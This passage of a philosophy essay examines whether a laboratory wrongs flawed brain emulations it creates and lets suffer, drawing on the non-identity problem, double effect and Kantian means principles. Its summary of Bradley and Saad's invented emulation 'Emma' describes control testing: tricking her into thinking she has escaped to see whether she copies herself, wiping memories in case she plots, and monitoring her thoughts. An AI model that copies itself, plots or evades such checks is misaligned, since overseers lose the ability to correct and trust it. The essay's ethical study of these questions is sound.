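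The laboratory would have little defence under Unruh's form of the constraint. Each version of the emulation is certain to suffer for 30 days once it starts, so its risk of suffering is as high as possible. The laboratory could object that a mind that does not yet exist has no earlier level of risk to raise, but that objection depends on whether creating someone can harm them.

MacAskill and Mogensen's own way out of paralysis looks more promising for the laboratory, though it addresses remote harms that nobody can predict. They suggest that people may act if they devote themselves to improving the very long-term future, since the good they aim at is then on the same scale as the harms they cannot foresee. Preventing an AI catastrophe is the sort of project they have in mind. But the laboratory knows in advance that each version will suffer. Unless it rejects the constraint against doing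 harm altogether, it has to show that the catastrophe is bad enough, and its chance of preventing it high enough, to justify making each version suffer.

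## Creating a mind in order to experiment on it

The laboratory can argue that an action harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The man under the boulder meets this condition because he would have been fine if nobody had pushed it. A flawed version of an emulation does not, because that version would never have existed if the laboratory had not run it, and someone who never exists is not better off than someone who does. On this view, starting the version does not harm it, however bad the next 30 days are.

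If this is right, a constraint against doing harm does not apply to starting the run. The reasoning seems suspect, and philosophers have argued for more than forty years about where it goes wrong, because it also applies to having children.

### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child and, because she is so young, gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a better start, but that child would have come from a different egg and been a different person. Most people think she should have waited, even though it is hard to see what complaint her actual child has against her, since that child has a life worth living and would not have existed if she had waited.

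The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose a community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves its distant descendants much poorer. Conserving the resources would have changed who had children and when. As in the paralysis argument, tiny changes in timing are enough to produce different people, so these descendants would not have existed if the community had conserved.

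The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents the difficulty as a clash between these judgements and the idea, in Parfit's words, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, credits Parfit, Robert Adams and Thomas Schwartz with discovering the argument independently. Kavka's example is harder to dismiss. A couple signs a contract to conceive a child and, for $50,000, hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have conceived at another moment, if at all, and this child would not exist. The laboratory's position is much the same, since it also creates someone for a purpose that it knows will be bad for them.

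David Boonin accepts that the couple does nothing wrong. He thinks we believe otherwise because in ordinary life a miserable person has usually been made worse off by something. Few philosophers agree. Others drop the requirement that a wrong must be bad for somebody, and judge choices by how much wellbeing the resulting world contains. They can quickly answer the laboratory, because the distress makes the world worse whoever feels it, but they give up the protection that Quinn wanted for individuals. If the laboratory wrongs the versions themselves, the wrong must lie in something it does to them.

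### What the version would otherwise have had

The non-identity problem in its standard form is about lives worth living, and Boonin limits his conclusion to such lives. In the standing case, a version's whole life is 30 days of distress. If it makes sense to compare a life with never existing, this life is worse, so creating the version harms it even by the laboratory's own definition of harm.

David Heyd argues that existence can't be compared with nonexistence, so nobody can be worse off for having come into existence, however dreadful their life is. He concludes that creating such a life is neither permissible nor wrong. But his view implies that someone who creates a person purely to suffer does not harm that person by creating them. This seems a better reason to reject the view than to excuse the laboratory.

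The emulation's memories of decades of ordinary life, many of them happy, do not help the laboratory's case. If those years belong to the emulation, it is the same person who was scanned, and that person existed before the run. The scanning may have killed them, but being dead is no worse than 30 days of distress followed by deletion. If the years belong only to the donor, the emulation has had no good life of its own.

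A version might also have been able to exist in a better state. Suppose version 412 cannot unlearn fear. The engineers might have waited a year, corrected the rule responsible and run the same scan. If that would have been the same mind with a healthier start, running it early made it worse off, and the non-identity problem does not arise. Some philosophers claim that even a child conceived from a different egg and sperm could have been the same child. That is hard to believe, but a similar claim about two runs of one scan is more plausible, though there is no settled theory of when two runs are one mind.

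In any case, the defence applies only while the staff are deciding whether to start, because only then is the alternative never existing. Once the version exists, they can pause it, dull the distress or repair the fault. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, discusses children whose parents could have avoided the bad life only by having a different child, but whose conditions somebody can still improve. A running emulation is often in that position, and each further day of distress leaves it worse off than if the staff had paused it.

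A man who has a child only because he wants someone to beat still harms the child every time he hits it. Staff in the measurement variant likewise harm the version, because they inflict fear or pain on a mind that already exists. The laboratory might answer that it would never have started the version without intending to let it run for 30 days. In the debugging variant, that defence might excuse only the distress that occurs before anyone could reasonably have intervened.

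### Harm without a comparison

Some of these replies might not apply to a kinder laboratory. Suppose an unpreventable fault causes a version an hour of agony, after which it lives contentedly for years. Its life is worth living and it could not have had a different one, so according to the defence, starting that life did no harm.

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that something can harm a person without leaving them worse off overall. In Shiffrin's example, somebody drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. You may be much richer, but you have still been harmed.

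Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, explains why the comparative definition of harm seems natural. A surgeon who cuts you open to remove a swollen appendix causes pain, but without the operation you would have suffered more and died. Harman thinks the surgeon harms you but may do so because the reasons for operating are stronger. The surgery can seem harmless because you end up better off, but it no longer supports the comparative definition once we separate whether an action harms someone from whether it is permissible.

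On Harman's account, an action harms a person if it causes pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if the person would not otherwise have existed. If harm requires a comparison, the comparison is with a healthy life. An emulation has no biological body to damage, but Harman also counts the trauma a child suffers from inadequate parenting as harm, so causing mental distress is enough.

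Harman still has to explain why the benefits of existing do not make up for the harm. Suppose a lax policy on radioactive waste would save us some inconvenience but give many future people burns and cancers, and would also change who those people are. They would enjoy many things that they would not have enjoyed if we had rejected the policy. But if we rejected it, other people would exist and enjoy much the same things without the burns and cancers. The benefits roughly cancel, so what remains is to weigh serious harm to future people against inconvenience to us.

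This works less neatly when the alternative is to create nobody. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman calls these the hard cases, because nobody else would receive the benefits. A laboratory that declines the project creates nobody, so its choice looks like a hard case. But the versions in the standing case receive no benefits to weigh against the harm. The difficulty remains for the version that suffers for an hour and then flourishes, and the laboratory might well have a justification for creating it.

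Critics ask where to draw the line on harms of this kind. Every child will be ill and eventually die, so perhaps all parents harm their children. Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, argues that Shiffrin's reasoning does imply that having children is almost always wrong, although Shiffrin seems unwilling to conclude this. This is a real problem if the theory treats any harm as decisive. But the laboratory needs an account on which a month of unrelieved distress is not a harm, and doubt about whether colds and broken arms count as harms doesn't provide one.

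Another approach relies on rights. James Woodward gives the example of a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but it still violates his right. David Archard applies this idea to birth in *Wrongful Life*, arguing that people who knowingly create a child who cannot enjoy some right violate that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of an enslaved couple who cannot escape and whose child will also be a slave. It seems harsh to say that they wrong the child by having it. The couple who sell their child, by contrast, exploit it, and a laboratory that creates minds to learn from their faults also exploits them.

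### Causing the suffering or only the sufferer

A person must exist before anything can happen to them. A murder victim's parents have not killed anyone, although there would have been no victim without them. The laboratory might likewise say that it only supplies the mind and that the fault causes the harm.

In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser assumes that to harm someone is to stand in an appropriate relation to a harm they suffer, and asks whether parents stand in that relation when they conceive a disabled child instead of waiting to conceive a different one. In an example of Harman's, Tammy has a condition that will clear up in two months, but any baby she conceives now will be deaf because of it. Hanser's earlier work suggests that Tammy is not responsible for the circumstances that cause the deafness. Harman replies that you still have a reason not to act if your action will lead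 to a bad result because of something outside your control.

The laboratory is closer to the harm than Tammy is, because it chose the learning rules and wrote the code for the simulated lungs, and the harm doesn't require an outside intervention like a murderer's. Starting the run initiates the harm in Foot's sense, even though it starts the victim's life at the same moment.

Even if the engineers had only supplied the conditions, they would not be blameless. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) argue that lives rarely meet the strict test for existence itself to be a harm. They instead base the wrong of having children in terrible conditions on parental responsibility. People who decide to bring someone into the world owe that person a decent chance in life. A laboratory that plans a mind's first month and its deletion has taken on at least as much responsibility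 as a parent.

### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025) examine this responsibility in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* through an invented emulation called Emma. They follow one character because mistreatment is easier to recognise when it happens to somebody in particular. They do not predict that a real emulation will have her history.

In the story, descendants of today's language models cause disasters in the late 2030s, and governments ban systems more advanced than the best one of 2030. By 2080, brain emulation has become the most promising route to general AI, and the ban does not cover it. A company called OpenMind, technically a non-profit, has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. Scientists have strong evidence that a perfect human emulation would be conscious, but most of the public ignores or rejects the idea, and employees who raise ethical concerns tend to leave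 quietly.

OpenMind builds Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to the volunteers' average. She is barely coherent, and at first nobody can tell whether she is conscious. The engineers adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. Her thinking becomes clear and consistent after about another million such years. This stage is closest to the debugging variant.

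Emma is now capable enough to be dangerous, so the company tests her values. It puts her in virtual worlds and often tricks her into thinking she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. It regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, in case she has begun to plot. Instead of letting her sleep, it resets her to a fresher state. She does her best office work when she believes she has just had a nap and is back from a nice holiday.

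A largely automated process then removes unwanted patterns of thought, partly by attaching stress, anxiety or fear to them until Emma stops having them. OpenMind subjects her to social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to check that her values hold, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on those values. This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years but just under two calendar years, which at five times human speed would take roughly a million copies running at once. Customers get limited access to her while groups of copies live in sealed virtual worlds for another 10 billion subjective years of testing. The company then releases her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

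Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs. OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her for this treatment, then destroys many instances of her and makes others suffer. It deceives her about where she is, brainwashes her by deleting beliefs it dislikes, and monitors her thoughts. It confines her, stunts her abilities and exploits her labour without fair pay. It also disenfranchises her by giving her no say in the rules she lives under. Because her mind has such an odd history, she may also undergo harms that no human could experience or imagine.

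Some of these wrongs are possible only if the victim is fairly competent. An emulation too confused to form beliefs would be hard to deceive, and nobody would pay for its work. Creation, destruction and suffering require much less competence, and all three occur in the standing case.

The charge of wrongful creation rests on how creating Emma differs from having a child. OpenMind makes Emma for its own purposes and does not plan to love her or make her happy for her own sake. It can foresee the harms to her, which are far greater than those in a typical human life and mostly not for her benefit. It may have to create and destroy many instances to get a usable one. Bradley and Saad add that a company, unlike a parent, does not need offspring for its own life to go well, and that OpenMind can hardly appeal to reproductive freedom when it must restrict Emma's freedom to reproduce.

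These points are not equally strong. Many people have had children partly to work on the farm, and a company that created happy emulations for profit might do them no wrong. The strongest point is that OpenMind knows what it will do to Emma and that most of it is not for her sake. The same is true of the laboratory, though its purpose is much better than profit.

The wrongs are difficult to remove one at a time. Saving backups might make OpenMind less likely to destroy someone, but it creates more minds that will need somewhere to live. The company could watch for brain states that accompany pain in humans, but a half-built emulation is often in states that no human brain enters. Disabling its capacity for pain might damage other abilities. Bradley and Saad also point out that the company's incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is easier than preventing suffering.

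### Paying for suffering with pleasure

OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good for her on balance, or make sure it is by giving her a lot of pleasure. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this hedonic offsetting. Bradley and Saad compare it to free-range meat, where a cow has a happy life before a painless death. Even if that is acceptable, most people buy cheaper meat from cows that had no such life, and companies would have the same reason to spend less on emulations' well-being.

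They also doubt that pleasure cancels a wrong. Schwitzgebel says you cannot justify punching a colleague by mentioning the pay rise you once helped her get. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenMind, because the colleague could have had the rise without the punch, while Emma perhaps could not have existed without the training. Harman's surgeon case shows that a benefit can sometimes justify a harm when the two are inseparable. But this could justify only the suffering that Emma's good life requires, and OpenMind inflicts a good deal of suffering to make her a safer product.

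The reply fails completely when the pleasure goes to someone else. If you steal from me, giving a stranger a generous present does not make it up to me. In the standing case, versions 1 to 999 each get 30 days of distress and are then gone, so they are not compensated by whatever good life the working emulation has, however happy it is.

The versions are more like siblings than like stages of one life, because none passes anything of its 30 days on to the next except an entry in the engineers' notes. This counts against a defence that could be offered, that all the versions are one person because they come from the same scan, and that people can benefit later from suffering they have forgotten. The laboratory may also regard the versions as interchangeable. Kamm (2000), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, considers what would follow if other people valued you only for features that a replacement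 could share. Your right to life and respect would not depend on their caring about you in particular.

To truly offset the harm, the laboratory would have to benefit the versions that suffered. It could save each one, repair it later and give it a good life, provided that the repaired mind was still the one that had suffered. At $40,000 an hour and ordinary human speed, one year of life for one version would cost about $350 million, and a year for all 1,000 would cost about $350 billion, roughly twelve times the original computing bill. Much cheaper machines would make this realistic, but only if the laboratory had saved the failed versions instead of deleting them.

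### Children and animals created for a purpose

Creating someone partly for another person's benefit need not wrong the person created. Some parents of a seriously ill child have used embryo selection to have another child with matching tissue, so that blood from the umbilical cord can treat the first. Critics worry that the parents are using this "saviour sibling", but the parents usually want the child as well, and taking cord blood does not hurt it. Having a child in order to take its heart would wrong the child, and it would be no excuse that the child would not otherwise have lived.

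Reproductive medicine often asks for evidence of safety before the child exists. According to *Wrongful Life and Procreative Decisions*, the President's Council, a US advisory body, rejected a proposal that involved taking cells from embryos, mainly because there were no long-term studies showing that this was safe for the future child. That may be too cautious about a procedure that many people regard as safe, but the emulation laboratory knows that its own procedure will go wrong hundreds of times.

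Animals bred for laboratories are closer to the flawed emulations, since most of them would not exist if nobody wanted to experiment on them. If the non-identity defence worked for the experiment as well as the breeding, burning a purpose-bred mouse would not harm it, but burning a wild mouse would. People who defend animal experiments rarely argue this way. They accept that the experiments harm the mouse, but say that the knowledge justifies the harm or that a mouse's interests count for less.

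### Power over a created mind

A healthy emulation would still be vulnerable, because whoever controls the computer can alter or erase it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares emulations to very small children, except that their dependence may last all their lives and they may have adult minds. Adults also become vulnerable, for example when they board a plane, but usually by choice, whereas nobody can ask an emulation for its consent before creating it.

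Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, turned into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child's body will contain an indestructible device, controlled by Balthasar, that can change the child's personality or kill it. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. Chomanski concludes that the wrong lies less in creating a vulnerable being than in what others can be expected to do with their power over it. In the standing case, the laboratory already knows before it starts that each version will spend its life in distress.

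In the real world, most people are neither saints nor sadists, so Chomanski looks for institutions that do not rely on goodwill. The members of licensing boards and research ethics committees have their own interests, and there is little solid evidence that such committees protect research subjects. Chomanski prefers competition between protection agencies. Emulations would earn money to pay an agency to protect them, and could switch to a rival if it failed them.

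A working emulation might manage this, but not one that cannot speak or hold a job. Chomanski suggests letting people sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages. This would suit badly damaged human emulations better than a market would, but someone outside the laboratory would still have to find out that they were in distress.

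## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

A version suffers for 30 days in both the debugging and measurement variants, but many people would find the measurement variant harder to justify because the distress is part of the plan rather than a by-product.

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes two hospital cases that differ in whether a death is a means or a side effect. In the serum case, doctors can save several dangerously ill patients only by killing someone and making a serum from the body. In the gas case, doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Doctors kill one person to save several in both cases, but only the serum doctors need the death to save the others, and the gas doctors would be glad if the sixth patient survived.

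### The doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. In the standard example, a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Supporters of the doctrine condemn terror bombing but think tactical bombing can be permissible.

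Historians usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who defended killing in self-defence provided that the defender did not intend to kill. Later Catholic writers gave it four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out roughly as follows:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent does not aim at the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect were possible without it.
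3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

Michael Walzer argued that agents must also accept some extra risk or cost to keep the side effect small.

The doctrine does not excuse every harm that the agent would rather have avoided. Foot compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with imagined gravediggers who sell the same oil to get more business. Only the gravediggers want anyone to die, but the merchants are murderers too, because earning a living is nowhere near important enough to justify the deaths.

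In the measurement variant, the staff intend the distress and use it to get their results. The traditional doctrine therefore forbids the experiment, however useful it is. Many modern supporters of the doctrine say only that harm as a means needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect.

The debugging variant is easier to justify, because the same fault causes both the distress and the engineers' knowledge, and neither has to cause the other. But in practice, an engineer might find a fault because the emulation screams. If the engineers take the scream as a sign that something is wrong and stop the run, they have used a harm that they did not seek. If they keep the version running because its distress still gives them information, they want the distress to continue, and during that time they are doing the same thing as the measurement staff.

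The length of the runs matters for the same reason. Stopping each run after three days instead of 30 would cut the total from about 82 years of distress to about eight, and would save nine-tenths of the computing bill. A laboratory would need a good reason to insist on 30 days, such as that some faults in learning might take weeks to appear. But if the engineers wanted to see how distress develops over a month, the distress would no longer be a side effect.

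Foot used the gas case to argue against the doctrine. The sixth patient's death is a side effect, yet Foot thinks the hospital must not make the gas, and that the patient's relatives would probably win if they sued. The hospital would still be doing harm in order to help others. So would the laboratory, even if it proved that the distress was a side effect. Foot concedes that using someone can be particularly revolting, and that this might decide some cases.

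### Allowing harm as a means

People can also allow harm as a means. Suppose one patient needs a hospital's entire stock of a drug to survive, while five others each need only a fifth of it. Doctors who treat the five allow the first patient to die as a side effect. Suppose instead that someone about to feed a starving beggar decides not to because medical researchers need bodies. This person also only lets someone die, but intends the death as a means of providing a body.

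*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) discusses a similar pair of cases from Quinn. In both, doctors face a new and deadly disease and have too few resources to treat everybody. In one, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and let the others go without. In the other, they leave the stubborn cases untreated to study the disease. Double effect makes the study harder to justify, even though the doctors do not infect anyone.

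*The Scope of the Means Principle* gives a starker example, in which Billy slips on ice into the path of a runaway trolley. The trolley will paralyse him, but his body will slow it and save five people further along from the same fate. Sarah could easily catch him, but holds back so that the trolley will hit him. This seems about as bad as pushing him. If so, wanting a harm for its usefulness can remove most of the moral difference between allowing it and causing it. Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, accordingly states the doctrine of double effect so that it covers harms people allow as well as harms they cause.

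In the standing case, people who decline the project normally accept the risk of an AI catastrophe as a side effect of refusing to hurt anyone. But suppose an official refuses to fund the laboratory in the hope that a small AI disaster will frighten governments into acting. The official does not cause the disaster but is counting on other people's deaths, which is morally much worse than refusing out of concern for the emulations.

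### Needing the mind but not its distress

The debugging variant falls somewhere between the serum case and the gas case. In the gas case, the doctors' plan would work just as well if the sixth patient's room were empty. The engineers don't need the emulation to be distressed, but they can't debug it without running it. A closer comparison would be a hospital that could make its gas only by pumping it through a patient's lungs, causing scars that are of no use to the doctors.

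Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that a harm is harder to justify when the agent deliberately involves someone in something because their involvement will be useful, and this involvement harms them. Quinn calls this direct agency, even if the harm itself is useless or unwelcome to the agent. Agency is indirect when the harm falls on someone who plays no part in the plan, as in the gas case. The laboratory runs each version to learn from it, and running the version hurts it, so both variants involve direct agency.

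Quinn also distinguished between profiting from a victim's presence and removing a victim who is in the way. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, calls these exploitative and eliminative agency. The serum doctors exploit their victim, since they could not make the serum without the victim. In one of McMahan's examples of eliminative agency, you are fleeing a murderer across a narrow, wobbly bridge, and you shake it so that a hiker blocking your path falls off. You would have been better off if the bridge had been empty. Quinn suggested that exploiting someone is harder to justify than eliminating them, though McMahan thinks it is also wrong to make the hiker fall.

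Running a flawed emulation is exploitative in both variants, because the laboratory created the emulation out of need and the emulation was not in anyone's way. Deleting a version to free the machine for the next one looks more like elimination, but the laboratory put that mind there, so it can hardly use the obstruction to justify the deletion.

Two other accounts support Quinn about the debugging variant. Jonathan Quong asks whether the agent's plan could have succeeded if the victim and the victim's property had been absent. Without an emulation there would be nothing to debug, so by this test the laboratory uses the emulation, whatever the engineers intend. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) applies the constraint when an agent intends to affect someone in a way that the agent believes will, or probably will, seriously harm them. After a few hundred distressed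 versions, the engineers almost certainly believe that the next one will probably be seriously harmed too.

The traditional doctrine asks whether the agent aims at the harm, so using the mind is not enough. Some ordinary cases, such as jury service, seem to support this view. A court deliberately involves jurors in its business and restricts their liberty, yet few people think it needs an extraordinary justification. Quinn answers that direct agency matters only when the victim already has a right against the treatment. McMahan answers that jurors have a duty to serve, which cancels the usual objection, as consent or guilt can in other cases. Neither answer helps the laboratory, because if emulations have any rights, they surely have one against a month of distress, and none of them has agreed to it, deserved it or had a duty to endure it.

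### Treating someone merely as a means

Quinn explains the constraint in loosely Kantian terms, arguing that people who harm others by direct agency presume that their victims are available for their purposes. Fischer and colleagues find this obscure, and point out that the victims of side effects have not agreed to anything either. But Quinn's charge is unusually easy to understand in the laboratory's case, because the laboratory made the emulations for its own purposes.

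Kant's formula of humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The formula allows some uses of people, such as when diners and waiters use each other to get food and tips. It is hard to say what "merely" adds.

In Samuel Kerstein's account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, you use another person if you intentionally do something to or with them to achieve an end, and intend their presence or participation to help. By this definition, an usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, but the laboratory uses its emulations in both variants.

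One way to decide whether this use is "merely" as a means is to ask whether the victim could share the agent's end in using them. In Kant's example, a borrower gets a loan by falsely promising to repay it. The lender needs the money back to pay the rent, and could not rationally pursue both that end and the borrower's. On this account, you use someone merely as a means if your end conflicts in this way with one of theirs, and they would not give theirs up even if they knew what you were doing.

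In the measurement variant, the staff want to keep an emulation frightened and see how it behaves. The emulation wants the fear to stop and will not give up wanting that, so they treat it merely as a means. In the debugging variant, whether the engineers treat the emulation merely as a means depends on which of their ends we consider. A distressed emulation would presumably badly want them to find the fault. But it could hardly share their plan to leave it running for the rest of the month, delete it and give the benefit of the repair to a successor. If they instead paused each version and repaired that same one, they would come much closer to pursuing an end it could share.

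Christine Korsgaard asks instead whether the agent's behaviour prevents the other person from choosing whether to contribute. By this test both variants are wrong, but the test may rule out too much. Suppose lost hikers secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask the way. The stranger has no choice about helping them, yet the hikers hardly seem to do anything terrible.

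Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, argues that you must, as a matter of principle, make your use of others conditional on their genuine consent. In one example, a genocidal dictator selects people for dangerous medical experiments, and one of them happens to agree because the results would benefit humanity. The dictator would have gone ahead anyway, so it would be odd to say that she uses everyone merely as a means except the man who agreed. The laboratory is in the same position if it would run all 1,000 versions whatever they said, even if one of them shared the donor's worries about AI and urged the staff to continue. Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means*, objects that accounts based on consent go wrong in fairly simple cases, but these accounts don't look weakest when applied to secret and dangerous experiments.

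Derek Parfit took "merely" more literally. Someone might kill one person as a means of saving many, but refuse to do it to save only a few, and sacrifice a great deal to make the death painless. Such a person cares about the victim and so, on Parfit's reading, does not treat the victim merely as a means. *The Mere Means Objection* likewise denies that utilitarians treat anyone merely as a means, although their theory can require harming some people to help others. By this standard, a laboratory that spent heavily on relieving its emulations' distress, and would never have caused that distress for profit, might not be treating them merely as means, even in the measurement variant.

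Regret would improve our opinion of the staff more than it would justify the experiment. McMahan points out, in discussing exploitative killing, that the main objection is to using people harmfully without their consent, and someone could have an ugly attitude towards others without ever doing that. A frightened emulation would have much the same complaint even if the staff felt terrible about frightening it.

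### How finely to describe an intention

Foot describes cavers trapped by rising floodwater because a fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave. If they blew him up with a stick of dynamite, nobody would accept their claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. But it is hard to say how closely a harm must be connected with what someone intends for it to count as intended too. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

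Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they came back to life afterwards, the plan would still have worked. On a strict view of intention, then, the terror bomber does not intend their deaths, so the doctrine of double effect no longer rules out terror bombing, the clearest example of what it is meant to rule out.

The measurement staff could try the same excuse. They need distress, but perhaps only because it changes how an emulation behaves, so they might say that they intend the behaviour and merely foresee the feeling. The debugging engineers could go further and deny that they use anybody, since they need a program to run and would be just as happy if it ran without experiencing anything.

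These excuses are not much better than the cavers'. In the standing case, running the program keeps the suffering mind in existence, and the staff know it. Both excuses fail under McMahan's revised doctrine, because the constraint applies when people intend something that they believe will bring serious harm with it. Engineers who sincerely believed that the program was not conscious would have a better excuse, although the belief might be careless.

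Quinn hoped to avoid the closeness problem. The terror bomber certainly intends the bombs to hit the civilians, so we need not settle whether the bomber also intends their deaths. Fischer and colleagues reply that the problem comes back. In their example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he tricks Sam into driving to a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing nearby and will kill Sam. Sam's absence is useful to Jack, and the journey that achieves it kills Sam, so Jack's agency is direct on Quinn's account, yet the death looks like a side effect. Quinn could require the harm to come from exactly the feature that is useful, but terror bombing would then count as indirect too, because the bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead. The debugging engineers' agency would also count as indirect, because they use the record of the fault, while the emulation is hurt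 by how the fault feels.

Fischer and colleagues also doubt that direct agency is always harder to justify. Suppose a bomb threatens some valuable books. You could save them by asking Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry away the box containing it, or by carrying the bomb across the library yourself and leaving it next to her. Mary dies either way. You use her only in the first case, but the second seems just as hard to justify.

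The comparison may be misleading because no one could justify killing Mary to save some books. If the bomb threatened five people, moving it towards Mary would be like turning the trolley, which most people accept. Many of them would probably still think it wrong to send her off with the bomb without her knowing. That suggests that using a person does make a moral difference, even if Quinn has not described that difference exactly.

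Moral disapproval affects whether people describe a harm as intended, just as it affects whether they describe it as done or allowed. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. For example, people may say that a bystander who turns a trolley to save five people only foresees the death of the one person on the other track, but that a bystander who turns it to save a rare wildflower intends that death. In both cases, the death does not help the bystander achieve their goal. The same bias could affect judgements about the debugging engineers.

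### Whether intentions affect what is permissible

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that the doctrine of double effect is wrong to make the permissibility of an act depend on the agent's intention. Suppose a patient in terrible pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but will also be fatal, and the only available doctor would inject it in order to kill. If that intention makes the injection wrong, the patient has to go on suffering because of what the doctor intends, which Thomson found absurd.

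T. M. Scanlon similarly argues that an intention to harm does not make an otherwise permissible act wrong, though it can show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, raises a related objection to Quinn. People can act for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable even when they do something the doctrine is supposed to permit. If those reasons made an act wrong, the doctrine would rule out some acts its supporters wanted to defend.

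Two technicians might work successive shifts on the same distressed emulation with the same settings, the day technician to find the fault and the night technician to study fear. Although it would be strange if the run became wrong every evening, their aims would lead them to act differently if the emulation unexpectedly calmed down. The day technician would be pleased, while the night technician would have to frighten it again. Foot makes a similar observation about the driver who steers the trolley towards one man. If the man survives, the driver does not get out and kill him, whereas a judge who frames an innocent man to pacify a mob has to make sure that he dies.

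Foot treats this as a difference in how certain the harm is, which would not show that intention matters in itself. There is also no such difference in the standing case, where every version is certain to suffer in both variants. But the difference could matter a great deal in a real laboratory, because debugging engineers would have every reason to look for ways to prevent distress, and measurement staff to make sure it occurred.

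Quong keeps the constraint on using people but makes it independent of intention, so it would cover both variants. McMahan's case of a passer-by at an accident counts against leaving intention out. The victim will die without first aid, and giving it carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catching a fatal disease. The passer-by is willing to take the risk until she notices that the victim carries an organ donor's card. She then lets him die because two of her friends need transplants. McMahan thinks she could permissibly have refused because of the risk, but not in order to obtain the organs. *The Scope of the Means Principle* reaches the same conclusion about a version of the icy pavement case in which Sarah would lose an arm by catching Billy. Scanlon could reply that these people reason appallingly but do only what they were free to do.

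An outside reviewer could not observe the technicians' intentions directly and would learn more from their written procedures. The claim that distress is a by-product is consistent with a rule that stops a run at the first sign of distress, but not with one that keeps the emulation frightened for a minimum number of hours.

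## Animal emulations and minds of uncertain moral status

The first emulations will almost certainly be of animals, and by the time the standing case begins, the laboratory will probably have run a long series of flawed mouse emulations. If those emulations could suffer, the laboratory will have done harm to them too. But many people who would never allow a painful experiment on an unwilling person accept one on a mouse.

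### Whether constraints protect animals

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described, but did not fully endorse, a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may not sacrifice one person to save five, but we may sacrifice one animal to save five animals or five people. Animals matter for their own sake, but no constraint forbids sacrificing them for the greater good. Judith Jarvis Thomson likewise thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five.

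If the hybrid view is right, using an emulated mouse as a means is no worse than harming it as a side effect. The measurement variant would then be as easy to justify with mice as the debugging variant, if the distress and benefits were the same. But a utilitarian counts a mouse's distress in full, so the laboratory would still have to show that the benefits outweighed the distress and that no gentler method would work as well.

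David Killoren and Robert Streiffer, among other philosophers, think the hybrid view matches common sense. Most people accept a well-run zoo, for example, but would be appalled by one that kept innocent humans, however happy they were. The hybrid view also implies that using animals is not wrong in itself, so anyone who objects to the use, and not just to the suffering, must reject it.

Tom Regan argued that a creature with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of its own has a value that does not depend on its usefulness to others, and was confident that this included adult mammals. Regan still held that if four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four, the dog should go overboard, because it has less to lose by dying. Regan would have said the same about a million dogs. But everyone in the lifeboat is already in danger, whereas an experimenter endangers animals that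 were safe. The lifeboat case is even less like that of a laboratory that creates emulated mice in order to debug them.

Kant thought that only rational beings have this kind of value, but some of his followers disagree. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* argues from Kantian premises that painful, invasive or fatal experiments on animals are wrong and that we have no right to perform them.

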